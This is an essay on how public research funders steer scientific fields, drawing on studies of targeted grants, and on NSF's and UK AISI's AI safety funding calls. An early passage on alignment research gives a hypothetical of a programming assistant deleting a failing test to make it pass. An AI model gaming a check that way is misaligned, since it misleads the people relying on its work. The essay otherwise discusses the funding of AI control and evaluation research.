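# How public research funders steer scientific fields, and what this suggests for AI safety research

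## Who funds research publicly, and what it means to steer a field

Governments pay for much of the world's basic research, mostly through specialised agencies that distribute an annual budget to scientists in universities, institutes and companies. These agencies usually award grants, which Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, define as upfront payments for research whose results nobody can specify in advance. The funder cannot reclaim the money if the project fails and gains no special rights if it succeeds. Officials of the US Public Health Service created this grant system in 1946 from expiring wartime medical contracts, and grants played little part in continental Europe until the European Union set up its own research council in 2007.

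A funder steers a field when it changes what researchers work on, not just how much they produce. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the financier George Soros paid for grants to more than 28,000 scientists there. Ganguli's 2017 study of the program, which Azoulay and Li cite, found that the grants more than doubled publications at the margin and kept people in science. These findings don't show whether anyone took up a new subject.

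### The main funders

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research in the United States across most fields other than medicine. It relies on peer review, in which scientists rate proposals from others in their field. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) estimates that the agency received 38,700 proposals in 2025 and funded 7,400, or 19%. The median research grant was about $154,000 a year, and the average grant ran for three years. The White House has asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half, which would lower the success rate to 8%. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that Senate appropriators prefer a modest increase and House appropriators a 20% cut, with a deadline of December 11. NSF's acting head leaves at the end of the year, and a Senate committee chair canceled the vote on the nominee to run the agency,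 according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US government created after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, works differently. It has six technical offices staffed with program managers, who usually serve a short term. They design research programs themselves, pick the teams and can stop or redirect them. Several governments have copied the model, including Britain, whose Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) calls these officials Programme Directors. ARIA is much smaller than a typical research council. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) lists 86 staff and 15 programmes, with more than £500 million committed.

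Most British public research money goes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the country's research councils. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* divides £38.6 billion over the four years from April 2026. About £14.5 billion is for "curiosity-driven" research, but only £3.3 billion of that pays for projects that applicants propose; much more goes to English universities as block grants. Another £8.3 billion supports government priorities. Artificial intelligence gets £1.6 billion across the priority and business budgets, and the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* describes it as UKRI's biggest single investment area. The £1.6 billion covers more than safety. It includes £452 million for supporting companies, as well as work that UKRI does for its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and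 Technology (DSIT). "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of six priorities in the accompanying strategy.

Governments have also begun to employ AI researchers directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests leading AI systems before their release and reports more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. Because both do research as well as influence other people's, a separate section covers them.

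| Funder | Budget for 2026 | What comes next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion requested for 2027; Congress undecided | NSF |
| DARPA | $4.32 billion | $5.04 billion requested for 2027 | DARPA |
| UKRI | £9.2 billion | £10.0 billion in 2029/30 | UKRI |
| ARIA | £220 million | £400 million in 2029/30 | DSIT (2025) |
| AISI | £60 million | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | DSIT |

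The British figures are for the financial year that began in April 2026. Those for ARIA and AISI come from an October 2025 plan, which the ministry treats as a guide. NSF's request leaves out a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship.

### From a budget to a paper

A legislature sets a research budget. A funder then calls for proposals, selects among them and signs contracts, and researchers do the work and publish the results. The funder, or the politicians above it, can intervene at every stage.

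Legislators set the total and often add instructions. In January 2026, Congress rejected most of the White House's proposed science cuts in a law that also carried numerous provisions on science policy (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*). Officials then divide the total, and this steers fields a good deal without attracting much notice. *IMHO* (Widder, 2026), an opinion piece that draws on NSF's own spending plan, compares 2024 with 2026. NSF's research account was $7,176.5 million in both years, but the directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46%, while the six older directorates, which cover disciplines such as biology and engineering, together lost 16%. Congress had said that none should fall by more than 5%. Widder criticizes the change, though the new directorate's gain explains only about a third of the older ones' losses.

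Next comes the call, the published invitation to apply. Researchers choose their own topics in an open call, also known as response mode, while the funder chooses them in a targeted call. Azoulay and Li give the example of ARPA-E, the US energy agency that follows DARPA's model. Its staff saw a gap in research on semiconductor materials and asked for high-voltage switching devices, roughly 200 to 2,000 volts. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) take proposals on almost any biomedical question. Few agencies use only one kind of call. DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, for instance, issues calls for particular programs and a general one for ideas that fall outside them. AISI's Alignment Project, which the UK government launched with grants of up to £1 million, is a clear example of a targeted call in AI safety.

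A subtler way to steer a field is to choose who reviews proposals, since reviewers decide what counts as good work. In 1958 the NIH created a review panel just for genetics. Its members organised symposia and set out methods for the young field, and within 20 years applications had risen about tenfold. Azoulay and Li present this as a model for establishing a new area, and it may well be one. But Watson and Crick had described the structure of DNA five years before the panel began, so some of those applications would surely have come without it.

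The contract determines how much control a funder keeps after awarding the money. Scientists on ordinary grants are free to change direction, and agencies rarely have the staff to object. ARIA's Programme Directors can stop a project and move its funding elsewhere, and in 2025–26 the agency redirected parts of its Safeguarded AI programme. NSF is also moving some of its money into awards that give it more control. Widder describes its new X-Labs awards as contracts worth $10 million to $50 million a year per team, with payments that depend on milestones.

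Funders also steer a field through the people they fund. NSF estimated that its 2025 budget would support 40,200 graduate students and 4,500 postdoctoral researchers. A funder has little say over what any of them writes, but its influence may last longest here. Students learn the methods of whatever project pays them, and established scientists lose time, skill and equipment if they change topic, a loss economists call the switching cost.

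### Alignment research and evaluation research

Alignment research, one of two kinds of AI work that recur below, tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. For example, a programming assistant told to make a failing test pass might delete the test. Working out how to train the assistant to fix the program, or to admit that it cannot, is alignment research.

Evaluation research measures what AI systems can do and how they behave, and checks how far anyone can trust those measurements. A second team might give the same assistant 200 repair jobs, run each one ten times with the instructions reworded, and calculate how much of its score is luck. The team doesn't change the assistant, but it may discover that last year's reported improvement was noise. The distinction matters to a funder because the two kinds of work need different skills, and one produces a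 method and the other a test.

### Change, persistence and additionality

Anyone who claims that a funder steered a field has to show whether researchers changed what they worked on, whether they stayed with the new topic after the grant ended (persistence), and how much of the change would not have happened without the money (additionality).

Counting the groups that say they work on a topic can greatly overstate a funding program's effect, as an invented example shows. A country spends £20 million on targeted calls for AI safety. When the program begins, ten research groups describe their work as safety research. Four years later 40 do, and the minister announces 30 new groups. Their papers show that 18 of the 30 are still testing how well image-recognition software copes with blurred photographs, as they did before, and have only added mentions of safety to their abstracts. The other 12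 have changed their research, and seven of those are still doing safety research two years after the money runs out. In a neighboring country of similar size without such a program, three groups moved into safety research over the same years and stayed. If the two countries are otherwise alike, three of the seven groups would have moved anyway, so the program's lasting effect is four groups.

The 18 groups were not necessarily dishonest. *Government Science Funding Isn’t a Precision Tool*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, points out that scientists can hire more students and temporary researchers if they describe their work in the terms a funder favors. Grant committees often judge work outside their own expertise and will not always notice, so counting titles and keywords overstates how much funders steer research. Comparing the methods, data and cited literature before and after the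 grant is a better check.

Budgets can mislead in the same way. UKRI (2026) lists £563 million for "strategic research" in 2025/26 under its old categories, and £1.9 billion for strategic government and societal priorities in 2026/27 under its new ones. UKRI warns that the old and new figures can't be compared directly, so the difference doesn't establish a threefold shift towards directed science. The new category also covers other spending, including £240 million for large-scale computing in 2026/27.

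Additionality is the hardest of the three to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the funding call. Azoulay and Li want funders to compare the scientists they support with similar scientists they do not and, where possible, to assign some money at random, but few programs have done so.

### Whether governments should choose the topics

The economic case for public funding goes back to Richard Nelson's 1959 article on basic research and Kenneth Arrow's 1962 essay on invention. Once a discovery is published, any number of people can use it, and the firm that paid for it cannot charge them all. Firms therefore spend less on research than would be worthwhile for society. Arrow added that research is risky, and that a single firm bears risk badly. A government could accept this argument and still let scientists study whatever they liked. The case for steering also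 requires that the shortfall be worse in some subjects than in others, which it often is. Firms put little money into malaria drugs because the patients cannot pay, and patents don't correct this because a patent is worth only what customers will spend. Some AI safety research is in a similar position. A technique for making AI systems reliable that every competitor can copy gives little advantage to the company that paid for it, though AI companies do fund some of this work.

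Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the classic case against steering in his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science*. He imagined a group of people doing a jigsaw puzzle together. They work fastest if all of them can see the whole table and each adds a piece whenever someone else's move opens a gap. If one person directed every move, they could go no faster than that person could think. Polanyi thought science worked in much the same way, because each researcher understands a small area and can judge the ones next to it, but nobody understands the whole well enough to direct it. He concluded that a central authority could damage the advance of science but could not shape it. One example that supports this view is RSA, the encryption method that made secure internet commerce possible. Ronald Rivest, then a young computer scientist, developed it with two colleagues in the 1970s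 using an NSF grant titled "concrete computational complexity", without any official having asked for it.

Examples like this are chosen because they succeeded, however, and many open grants from the same agencies led nowhere. Scientists also don't always spread out across different approaches when funders let them choose. The NIH, which relies largely on researchers' own proposals, for years put most of its Alzheimer's money into the hypothesis that a protein fragment called beta-amyloid causes the disease. Rival explanations were underfunded, and drugs aimed at amyloid failed repeatedly. Polanyi's argument depends on many people choosing independently, which doesn't happen when members of the same school of thought write and review a field's proposals.

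Azoulay and Li take a middle position, though they note that strong evidence has not always informed the debate. They think targeted programs make sense when a funder can say what it wants, and open calls when it cannot tell which areas are promising. By that rule, a government has a better case for ordering a test of whether an AI system can carry out a cyberattack than for ordering a method for making such a system trustworthy, because it can describe the test in some detail, while nobody can yet describe the method well enough to commission it.

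## Paying scientists to change topic

A funder that issues a targeted call hopes to attract scientists who work on other topics. The call's success therefore depends largely on how much it costs to attract them and whether they stay.

### The price of a small move

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, estimated that cost in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using records from the NIH. Most applicants to the NIH propose their own projects, but the agency also publishes "requests for applications", which are targeted calls with money set aside for them. NIH staff write these calls largely to cover areas where the agency has no active grants, though Congress also asks for work on particular diseases. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, for example, Congress requested research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for defences against dangerous pathogens.

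In his model, each scientist decides whether a competition is worth entering:

*V* = *W*(*s*, *p*, *n*, *X*, *ξ*) − *C*(*s*, *X*, *ξ*)

*V* is what the scientist can expect to gain by applying, *W* is the expected winnings and *C* is the effort of applying. The winnings depend on the total money in the call (*p*), the number of rivals the scientist expects (*n*) and the similarity (*s*) between the call and the scientist's earlier papers. *X* covers facts the economist can observe, such as the year and the NIH institute, and *ξ* covers whatever the scientist cares about that the economist cannot observe. The scientist applies if *V* is greater than zero. Similarity affects both *W* and *C* because a specialist is more likely to win and has less to learn before writing a credible proposal. The formula includes rivals because more money attracts more of them. If a call's budget quadruples and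 the number of applicants triples, each applicant can expect only a third more. An economist who ignored this would underestimate how much scientists care about money.

Myers measured similarity with an algorithm that compares two documents by the topics they share:

*Sim*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

The sum runs over all topics *j*. A topic's weight *w* rises with how often the topic occurs in the document and falls with how common it is in the literature. Discussing the Zika virus therefore adds a lot to two papers' similarity, while mentioning mice adds almost nothing.

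He found that scientists want a fourfold increase in expected funding to move their research by one standard deviation, a unit based on how far NIH applicants' new proposals usually are from their past papers. The abstract of his 2018 working version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as an extra $1 million a year. Together, the two figures imply that a scientist who would get about $330,000 a year for staying near their current topic wants about $1.3 million a year to move. A chart from the American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, shows that scientists respond much more to how close a call is to their own work than to its budget.

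One standard deviation is a short distance. The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A project close to that one would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. The average next project, one standard deviation further away, would be a monkey trial of a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Persuading the virologist to choose the second project over the first takes the fourfold increase in funding, although both are vaccine trials in the same animal. Another step of the same size leads to a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. If that step also required four times the funding, the total would be 16 times the original amount, or more than $5 million a year. This total is an extrapolation from Myers's estimate, but it gives an idea of why funders rarely use grant money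 alone to bring about large moves.

Changing topic is expensive partly because single pieces of laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000, and because a scientist's training shapes which problems look promising. Myers also cites research showing that scientists from neighboring fields move in after an eminent researcher dies unexpectedly, which suggests that a dominant figure can keep outsiders away whatever the funder pays. NIH staff aim their calls at neglected subjects, which scientists may have neglected for good reasons, so the estimated price of switching might partly reflect how unattractive those subjects are. Topics that come from Congress bias the estimate in the opposite direction, since lobbyists tend to favor diseases where the science is promising. Myers checked for both problems.

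His results on output are more encouraging for targeted calls. He concludes in the published paper that the scientists who apply for these grants are more productive, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost. (In the 2018 version, he judged the costs and benefits to be about equal.) Attracting these scientists is a gain for the NIH, but it may not be one for science as a whole, because they would presumably have been productive on another grant.

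### After the grant ends

Scientists who change topic for funding can also change back. Myers found that winners of the NIH's targeted grants at first published work close to the call but later moved away from it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Britain. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, followed 10,475 grants from two research councils now part of UKRI, one for engineering and the physical sciences and one for biology. About 900 of the grants were for priorities the councils had set, and the rest were for ideas the researchers had proposed.

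Madsen and Nielsen sorted each grantee's papers into 868 topics, according to which papers cite each other, and worked out what share of the papers fell into each. They then compared the shares from different periods with a standard measure called cosine similarity, which is 1 if the mix of topics is identical and 0 if the periods have no topic in common. A chemist who wrote only about catalysts, and then divides her papers equally between catalysts and batteries, scores 0.71. Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, a doctoral dissertation that contains a working version of the study, reports these averages:

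| Papers compared | Targeted grants | Open grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant and from the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Before the grant and after it | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| From the grant and after it | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Researchers with targeted grants changed topic more than other grantees during the grant, but nearly all of the difference disappeared afterwards. The pattern was the same among grantees with similar careers and grants, where the gap was 0.084 during the grant and 0.021 afterwards, about a quarter as large. In a second statistical model, which better handles researchers who changed topic completely or not at all, the later gap was 0.015 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

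A minority of targeted grantees might have changed subject for good without this showing in the averages, and there is a faint sign that some did. During the grant, 33% of targeted grantees were among the quarter of researchers whose topics had changed most, compared with 24% of the others. After the grant, the figures were 28% and 25%. A funder trying to start a field might be satisfied with those three extra researchers in every hundred if they were good.

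The British study probably understates what a sharply defined call can do. The biology council's priorities were broad subjects such as antimicrobial resistance, and the broader the subject, the more easily researchers can fit their existing work to it. Targeted proposals to the engineering council also had a higher success rate, which gave applicants a reason to describe their work as on topic. For the period during the grant, Madsen and Nielsen counted only the papers that grantees had reported as results of it, so a scientist with five other projects may have changed very little overall, even during the grant.

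### Energy researchers moved, the Swiss and Norwegians apparently didn't

Two recent studies seem to contradict each other. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) examined clean energy grants from NSF and the US Department of Energy. It compared the text of scientists' papers with the topics of the grants, both for scientists who won funding and for a control group with similar records. After the award, the funded scientists' work came closer to the grant topic than the control group's did. The Sloan Foundation (2020) funded the project to learn who does the research when an agency announces money for a new area of energy.

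Scientists changed topic most under ARPA-E, which explicitly tries to attract people who are new to clean energy, and less under the general calls of NSF's traditional directorates. This is roughly what Myers's model would predict, because applicants to a general call choose their own subject and most will choose one close to their existing work. Part of the difference also comes from whom ARPA-E picks. Newcomers have more room to change topic than specialists, since a battery specialist who wins a battery grant is already working on batteries. The difference would therefore shrink if ARPA-E picked specialists.

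The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work, looked at targeted programs of the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Research Council of Norway. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports no clear evidence that researchers with targeted grants changed topics more, or more abruptly, than researchers with open grants. Both groups changed gradually and by similar amounts. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but those researchers' other work shifted much less, as Madsen and Nielsen's method would lead one to expect. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, describes the project's data on 100 targeted programs with over 10,000 grants and 70 open programs with over 80,000, across these two funders and a Danish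 foundation.

RoRI says its findings don't show that targeted funding is ineffective, and most of the conflict with the energy study comes from what each team compared. Popp and colleagues asked whether scientists had moved towards a particular subject, while RoRI asked whether holders of targeted grants had moved further than holders of open grants. Suppose a Norwegian chemist wins a targeted grant and moves a fifth of her work to carbon capture, while a colleague with an open grant moves a fifth of his to a subject he picked himself. RoRI's comparison would show no difference between them, but the research council would still have got the extra work on carbon capture that it wanted.

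Timing probably accounts for some of the rest. The British figures show a real gap during the grant and hardly any afterward, so a comparison that includes the grant years will find more movement than one that starts after the grant ends. The programs also differ. RoRI found that funders use the label "targeted" for programs with very different aims and designs, and an average across 100 of them could easily hide a few that worked like ARPA-E.

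Self-selection is harder to rule out. Popp and colleagues matched grantees to scientists with similar records, but scientists with similar records can have different plans. Those who have already decided to work on solar cells will look for solar cell grants, and their later papers will then seem to be an effect of the funding. Measuring how much of the change in topic this explains would require following people who wanted the grant and didn't get it.

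### Rejected applicants in Sweden

*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) studies targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent funder of science, engineering and medicine. It compares the text of each call with the papers of winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the subject of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no further than rejected applicants.

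These figures come from a 2023 draft by Mancuso and Broström and may differ from the published ones. The foundation held 21 calls between 2011 and 2018 and funded 152 of 1,234 applications. Over the five years after a call, applicants moved towards its topic by about 12% of a standard deviation more than comparable non-applicants. The figure for rejected applicants alone was 11.6%. The difference between winners and losers was close to zero, with losers moving slightly more. Winners didn't publish significantly more than losers, so the lack of a difference isn't due to extra papers on other subjects diluting the winners' average.

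This finding has two possible explanations, with nearly opposite lessons for a funder. Mancuso and Broström lean towards an "application effect": people spend months developing ideas and finding collaborators for a serious proposal, and many rejected applicants then pursue the idea with other money. If so, the foundation influenced about eight times as many projects as it paid for, and the announcement had more effect than the grants. Alternatively, the applicants may have been planning to change topic anyway, in which case the call gave them another place to apply for money but didn't steer them.

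The draft offers some evidence against the second reading. If applicants had already started to move before the calls, they would have been drifting apart from non-applicants, and they were not. But a list of publications doesn't show an intention formed the year before, and Mancuso and Broström say they haven't definitively separated the effect of funding from the effect of selection. A funder could do so quite cheaply by listing ten suitable topics, picking five at random, announcing calls on those, and checking whether researchers near the chosen topics moved more than researchers near the other five.

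The Swedish result also conflicts with Myers's. In the NIH data, winners moved towards the call more than losers did for about five years. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the NIH may be a special case or that the two methods of measuring similarity differ. Another possible explanation is the availability of other funding, because rejected applicants can continue only if somebody else will pay. Other funding seems more likely for a software project than for a primate vaccine trial.

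### Projects that end up somewhere else

All of these studies treat the funded topic as fixed, but in practice projects change direction. *Why researchers change direction* summarises Coburn's 2025 interviews with 21 biomedical scientists, who described changes between the award and the publication as common. Experiments failed or produced something more interesting than the plan, and collaborators brought new data. Some changes were ordered, for example when institutions reassigned malaria researchers to COVID. One scientist compared funders to trains, which reach only the planned destination, and jeeps, which can explore. Twenty-one interviews can't establish how often projects change direction, but Coburn cites three studies from 2024, two of which she worked on, showing that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half of the time.

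A funder that counts only papers on its chosen topic will miss much of the research it paid for, and some of the progress on its topic will come from grants awarded for something else. This weakens the case for holding researchers closely to a plan. Coburn recommends that funders include some calls for proposals that encourage exploration, and that they tolerate failure and changes of direction.

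A US Air Force program for small companies provides a cleaner test of how tightly funders should specify a topic. The Air Force had long run competitions for particular products, and it added open ones in which companies could propose anything they thought it might use. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, which should be alike in most other respects. Winning an open award led to more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt the technology. Winning a conventional award did neither, and mainly led to further awards from the same program. The open competitions also attracted less established firms, although Howell and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the difference.

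This finding may be compatible with the energy study, in which general calls moved people least, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Howell and colleagues measured whether companies produced something useful, while Popp and colleagues measured whether academics changed subject. The open Air Force competitions also had a definite customer, and applicants had to work out what it needed. ARPA-E similarly states a technical goal and leaves the approach to the applicants. Both results could be true if capable outsiders are drawn by a clear problem and freedom over the method. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

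### Outsiders and insiders in AI safety

At Myers's prices, an agency with $4 million a year for alignment research could fund 12 groups whose work is already close to the topic, at about $330,000 each, or three groups one step further away, at about $1.3 million each. These prices come from biomedicine and may be too high for AI, where a newcomer needs computing power and some months of learning but no laboratory animals. AI methods also go out of date quickly, so a researcher gives up less by abandoning old ones. Even if moving cost half as much, the agency could recruit only six outside groups.

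There is some evidence that the insiders would also do better work. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, estimated how likely each of nearly a million biomedical papers was to be among the 5% most cited in its field. Teams with a lot of experience in a paper's topic were more than twice as likely to produce such a paper as teams with little, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The pattern persisted when Alnor compared papers by the same team in the same year. He concludes that funders who want more work on a subject should pay the people already doing it. However, citations favor insiders to some extent, since a known name in a field attracts them. Alignment is also so young that few teams have much experience to measure.

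Funding only the scientists already in a field does not move anyone to a new topic. It may let them do more, or keep them from leaving for better-paid jobs, and both can be worth the money. But the field does not grow, and once its members are fully occupied, further grants mostly help agencies compete for the same people. Dugoua (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, points out that economic models of energy research usually assume a fixed supply of scientists, and she uses doctoral dissertations to measure whether government funding can produce new ones. The economist Paul Romer had complained in 2000 that governments subsidise research without checking whether universities will train the people to do it. Students have little to lose by choosing a new topic, so for AI safety, funding a doctoral place is probably a cheaper way to add a researcher than a grant large enough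 to move a professor.

For established scientists, the distance between a new topic and their current work matters more than whether they count as outsiders to the field. Several fields are close to evaluation research. A statistician who designs clinical trials already knows how to tell a real improvement from noise, and an educational psychologist who builds exams knows how a test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Both could work on AI evaluations and still use most of their skills. A funder could attract them with a modest grant if the call for proposals described the measurement problem in terms they recognise. Outside machine learning, fewer fields are obviously close to alignment research, so the fourfold price is a more realistic guide there.

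The British results are a reason to set money aside for second grants. If researchers drift back when the funding expires, an agency that spends its whole budget on first awards will mostly pay for temporary changes of topic. It could instead make smaller first awards to more people, then offer longer support to those whose papers show that they have changed subject. If the Swedish finding holds elsewhere, the rejected applicants are worth following too. AISI and other funders of alignment research could record every applicant's publications for five years before and after a call, which would cost very little and would show whether the funding had led anyone to change topic.

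## Calls for AI safety proposals in the United States and Britain

In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for a new program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The name covers any system that uses machine learning, from self-driving cars to hospital software. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, and an allied foundation, Good Ventures. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two budget years on about 18 grants (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Small projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

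AISI's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025, had a similar purpose. NSF steered mostly through the text of its solicitation, whereas AISI also assigned its own researchers to rework proposals with the applicants.

### What NSF required

NSF described the dangers of AI broadly. The failures it listed included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to how alignment researchers describe their central problem. It also mentioned reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behavior that outside testing would miss.

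The compulsory parts of the application were narrower. Every proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF returned it without review if any was missing. Under "Components", applicants described the machine-learning parts of their system and why those parts suited it. Under "Rationale", they explained in plain language what safety meant for the whole system, defining it either mathematically or in terms of measurements. Under "Safety Plan", they stated the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe, and described at least partly automated methods for checking how safe it was. Under "Validation", they gave a plan for testing those methods, and larger projects had to include experiments on a real system.

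Some researchers can meet these requirements much more easily than others. An engineer who designs controllers for warehouse robots can write the safety plan in an afternoon, stating that the floor is dry, nobody runs faster than five metres a second, and the camera is accurate to within two centimetres. Someone who studies chatbots will struggle, because users can type anything and researchers don't agree on what a safe answer is.

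NSF also would not fund research on securing systems against attackers, or projects that made a system safer mainly by making it more accurate. The accuracy rule was a sensible way to keep researchers from relabelling ordinary work as safety research, since almost any improvement in machine learning can be called a safety improvement if it eventually leads to a safer product.

In the first round, 11 projects received a total of $10.9 million. Judging by the summaries NSF published, only two are clearly about generative AI. A Harvard team is working on mathematical guarantees that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior, and a team from UCLA and Illinois is writing algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on what a model generates. At least five concern robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous machines. For example, researchers at the University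 of Virginia look for rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then strengthen the software against them. None of the summaries mentions reverse-engineering a model.

The compulsory sections therefore probably influenced the choice of projects more than the list of dangers did. The mix of projects may also reflect who was available, since American engineering schools in early 2023 had many more specialists in control and verification than in chatbot safety. Comparing the rejected proposals with the funded ones would help settle this, but NSF keeps reviews confidential.

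The philanthropic partners had little formal influence after NSF issued the call. They observed the review and could read anonymous reviews and panel summaries, but NSF made the decisions. The solicitation gives the total budget but not the partners' share.

NSF has since marked the call as archived, without giving a reason. The program may have ended as planned, since the solicitation covered only the 2023 and 2024 budget years and the second and last deadline was in January 2024. It is harder to say what the grants produced. Grantees must file a public summary of their results within 120 days of the end of a grant. NSF paid for the first round from its 2023 budget, so the three-year grants should be ending about now, and the four-year ones will run until 2027. NSF also said it wanted to create a community of researchers, and it had grantees budget for an annual meeting that their students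 could attend. It will not be clear for another two or three years whether that community outlasts the funding.

### Questions written for each discipline

AISI opened the Alignment Project with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. That was more than the roughly $12 million Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

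Projects had to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, which researchers call AI control, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. Almost any alignment research fits one of these descriptions, so the 11 areas in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* show its priorities more clearly. Several are familiar to AI safety researchers, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), benchmark design and AI control. Others are from more distant fields, including cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic theory and cognitive science. AISI said it deliberately concentrated on areas the AI safety community underrates.

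UK AISI also wrote separate questions for each discipline and suggested that readers go straight to their own, according to its *Our priority research areas*. One of the questions for economists, which they can start on without having trained a language model, is how to predict the behavior of powerful AI systems. Researchers can extrapolate from today's models or calculate the best strategy for an ideal agent, with or without limits on its computing power. UK AISI asked whether behavioral economics, the study of how people actually make decisions, offers another approach that would give different predictions.

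Questions like this make it easier for researchers to switch, because they make the call look close to 11 kinds of work. But a researcher who finds a familiar question may not have to change much to answer it. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for example, won a grant to test a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. The optimiser's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make training outcomes easier to predict and steer. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed the method, so the grant pays for testing it at a larger scale and asking whether it helps with alignment. That could be a very good use of the money, but it is a smaller change of direction than the phrase "multidisciplinary effort" suggests.

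### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had six weeks to submit a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem and 500 on what they would deliver. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, fewer than 13%, and funded 60. The overall success rate was below 8%, less than half of NSF's in 2025.

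Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, based on the short form. AISI's own researchers, whom it calls Research Sponsors, reviewed the applications. They judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver, and an application had to pass on all five. The timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week for this. If AISI kept to it, the sponsors together reviewed more than 100 applications a day.

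Each shortlisted team then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on a full proposal. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes how sponsors helped clarify scope and objectives, commented on methods and risks, matched the budget to the research and made a final check before submission. Teams also worked on their "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to safer AI. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposals, a rule meant to stop them from arguing for projects they had helped write.

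Suppose a complexity theorist wants to prove that two AI systems debating each other will expose each other's lies if both reason perfectly. Her sponsor points out that real models don't reason perfectly and suggests spending the second half of the project on experiments with a real model. She agrees, because the sponsor knows what the panel wants, and hires a programmer instead of a second theorist. NSF's outside reviewers could have made the same criticism, but she would usually have read it after the funding decision.

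AISI kept this closer contact after the award. It pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and they usually have a monthly call with the sponsor. If a team can't finish, the funders may stop the grant or ask for part of the money back. Projects normally last between six months and two years, while NSF's grants could run for three or four years. The close contact helps AISI notice a failing project early, but it also makes unplanned changes of direction harder.

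Nobody outside AISI can tell how much the sponsors changed the research, since that would require comparing the short forms with the final proposals. But the process happened to create a useful comparison group, because 41 teams got a sponsor's help but no money, while more than 700 applicants got neither. If the 41 go on to do alignment research anyway, that would be evidence for Mancuso and Broström's "application effect". The 41 were stronger than the rest to begin with, so it is fairer to compare them with the 60 winners.

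When AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. In a notice on the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it now says, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programs. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, and a researcher who spent the spring doing so has lost some time. The change also matters for whether researchers continue this work after their grants end, because the shortest funded projects may already have finished and the longest should end by about 2028.

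### The projects and their first results

Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that AISI's 60 projects come from eight countries. The average grant is about £450,000. One team, made up of the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues, works on mechanism design, which asks how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time and the resulting trade-offs. They will also study "memory design". A developer can build an AI system that forgets a conversation, which nobody can order a human negotiator to do, so the people who write the rules have an option that economists have rarely had to consider.

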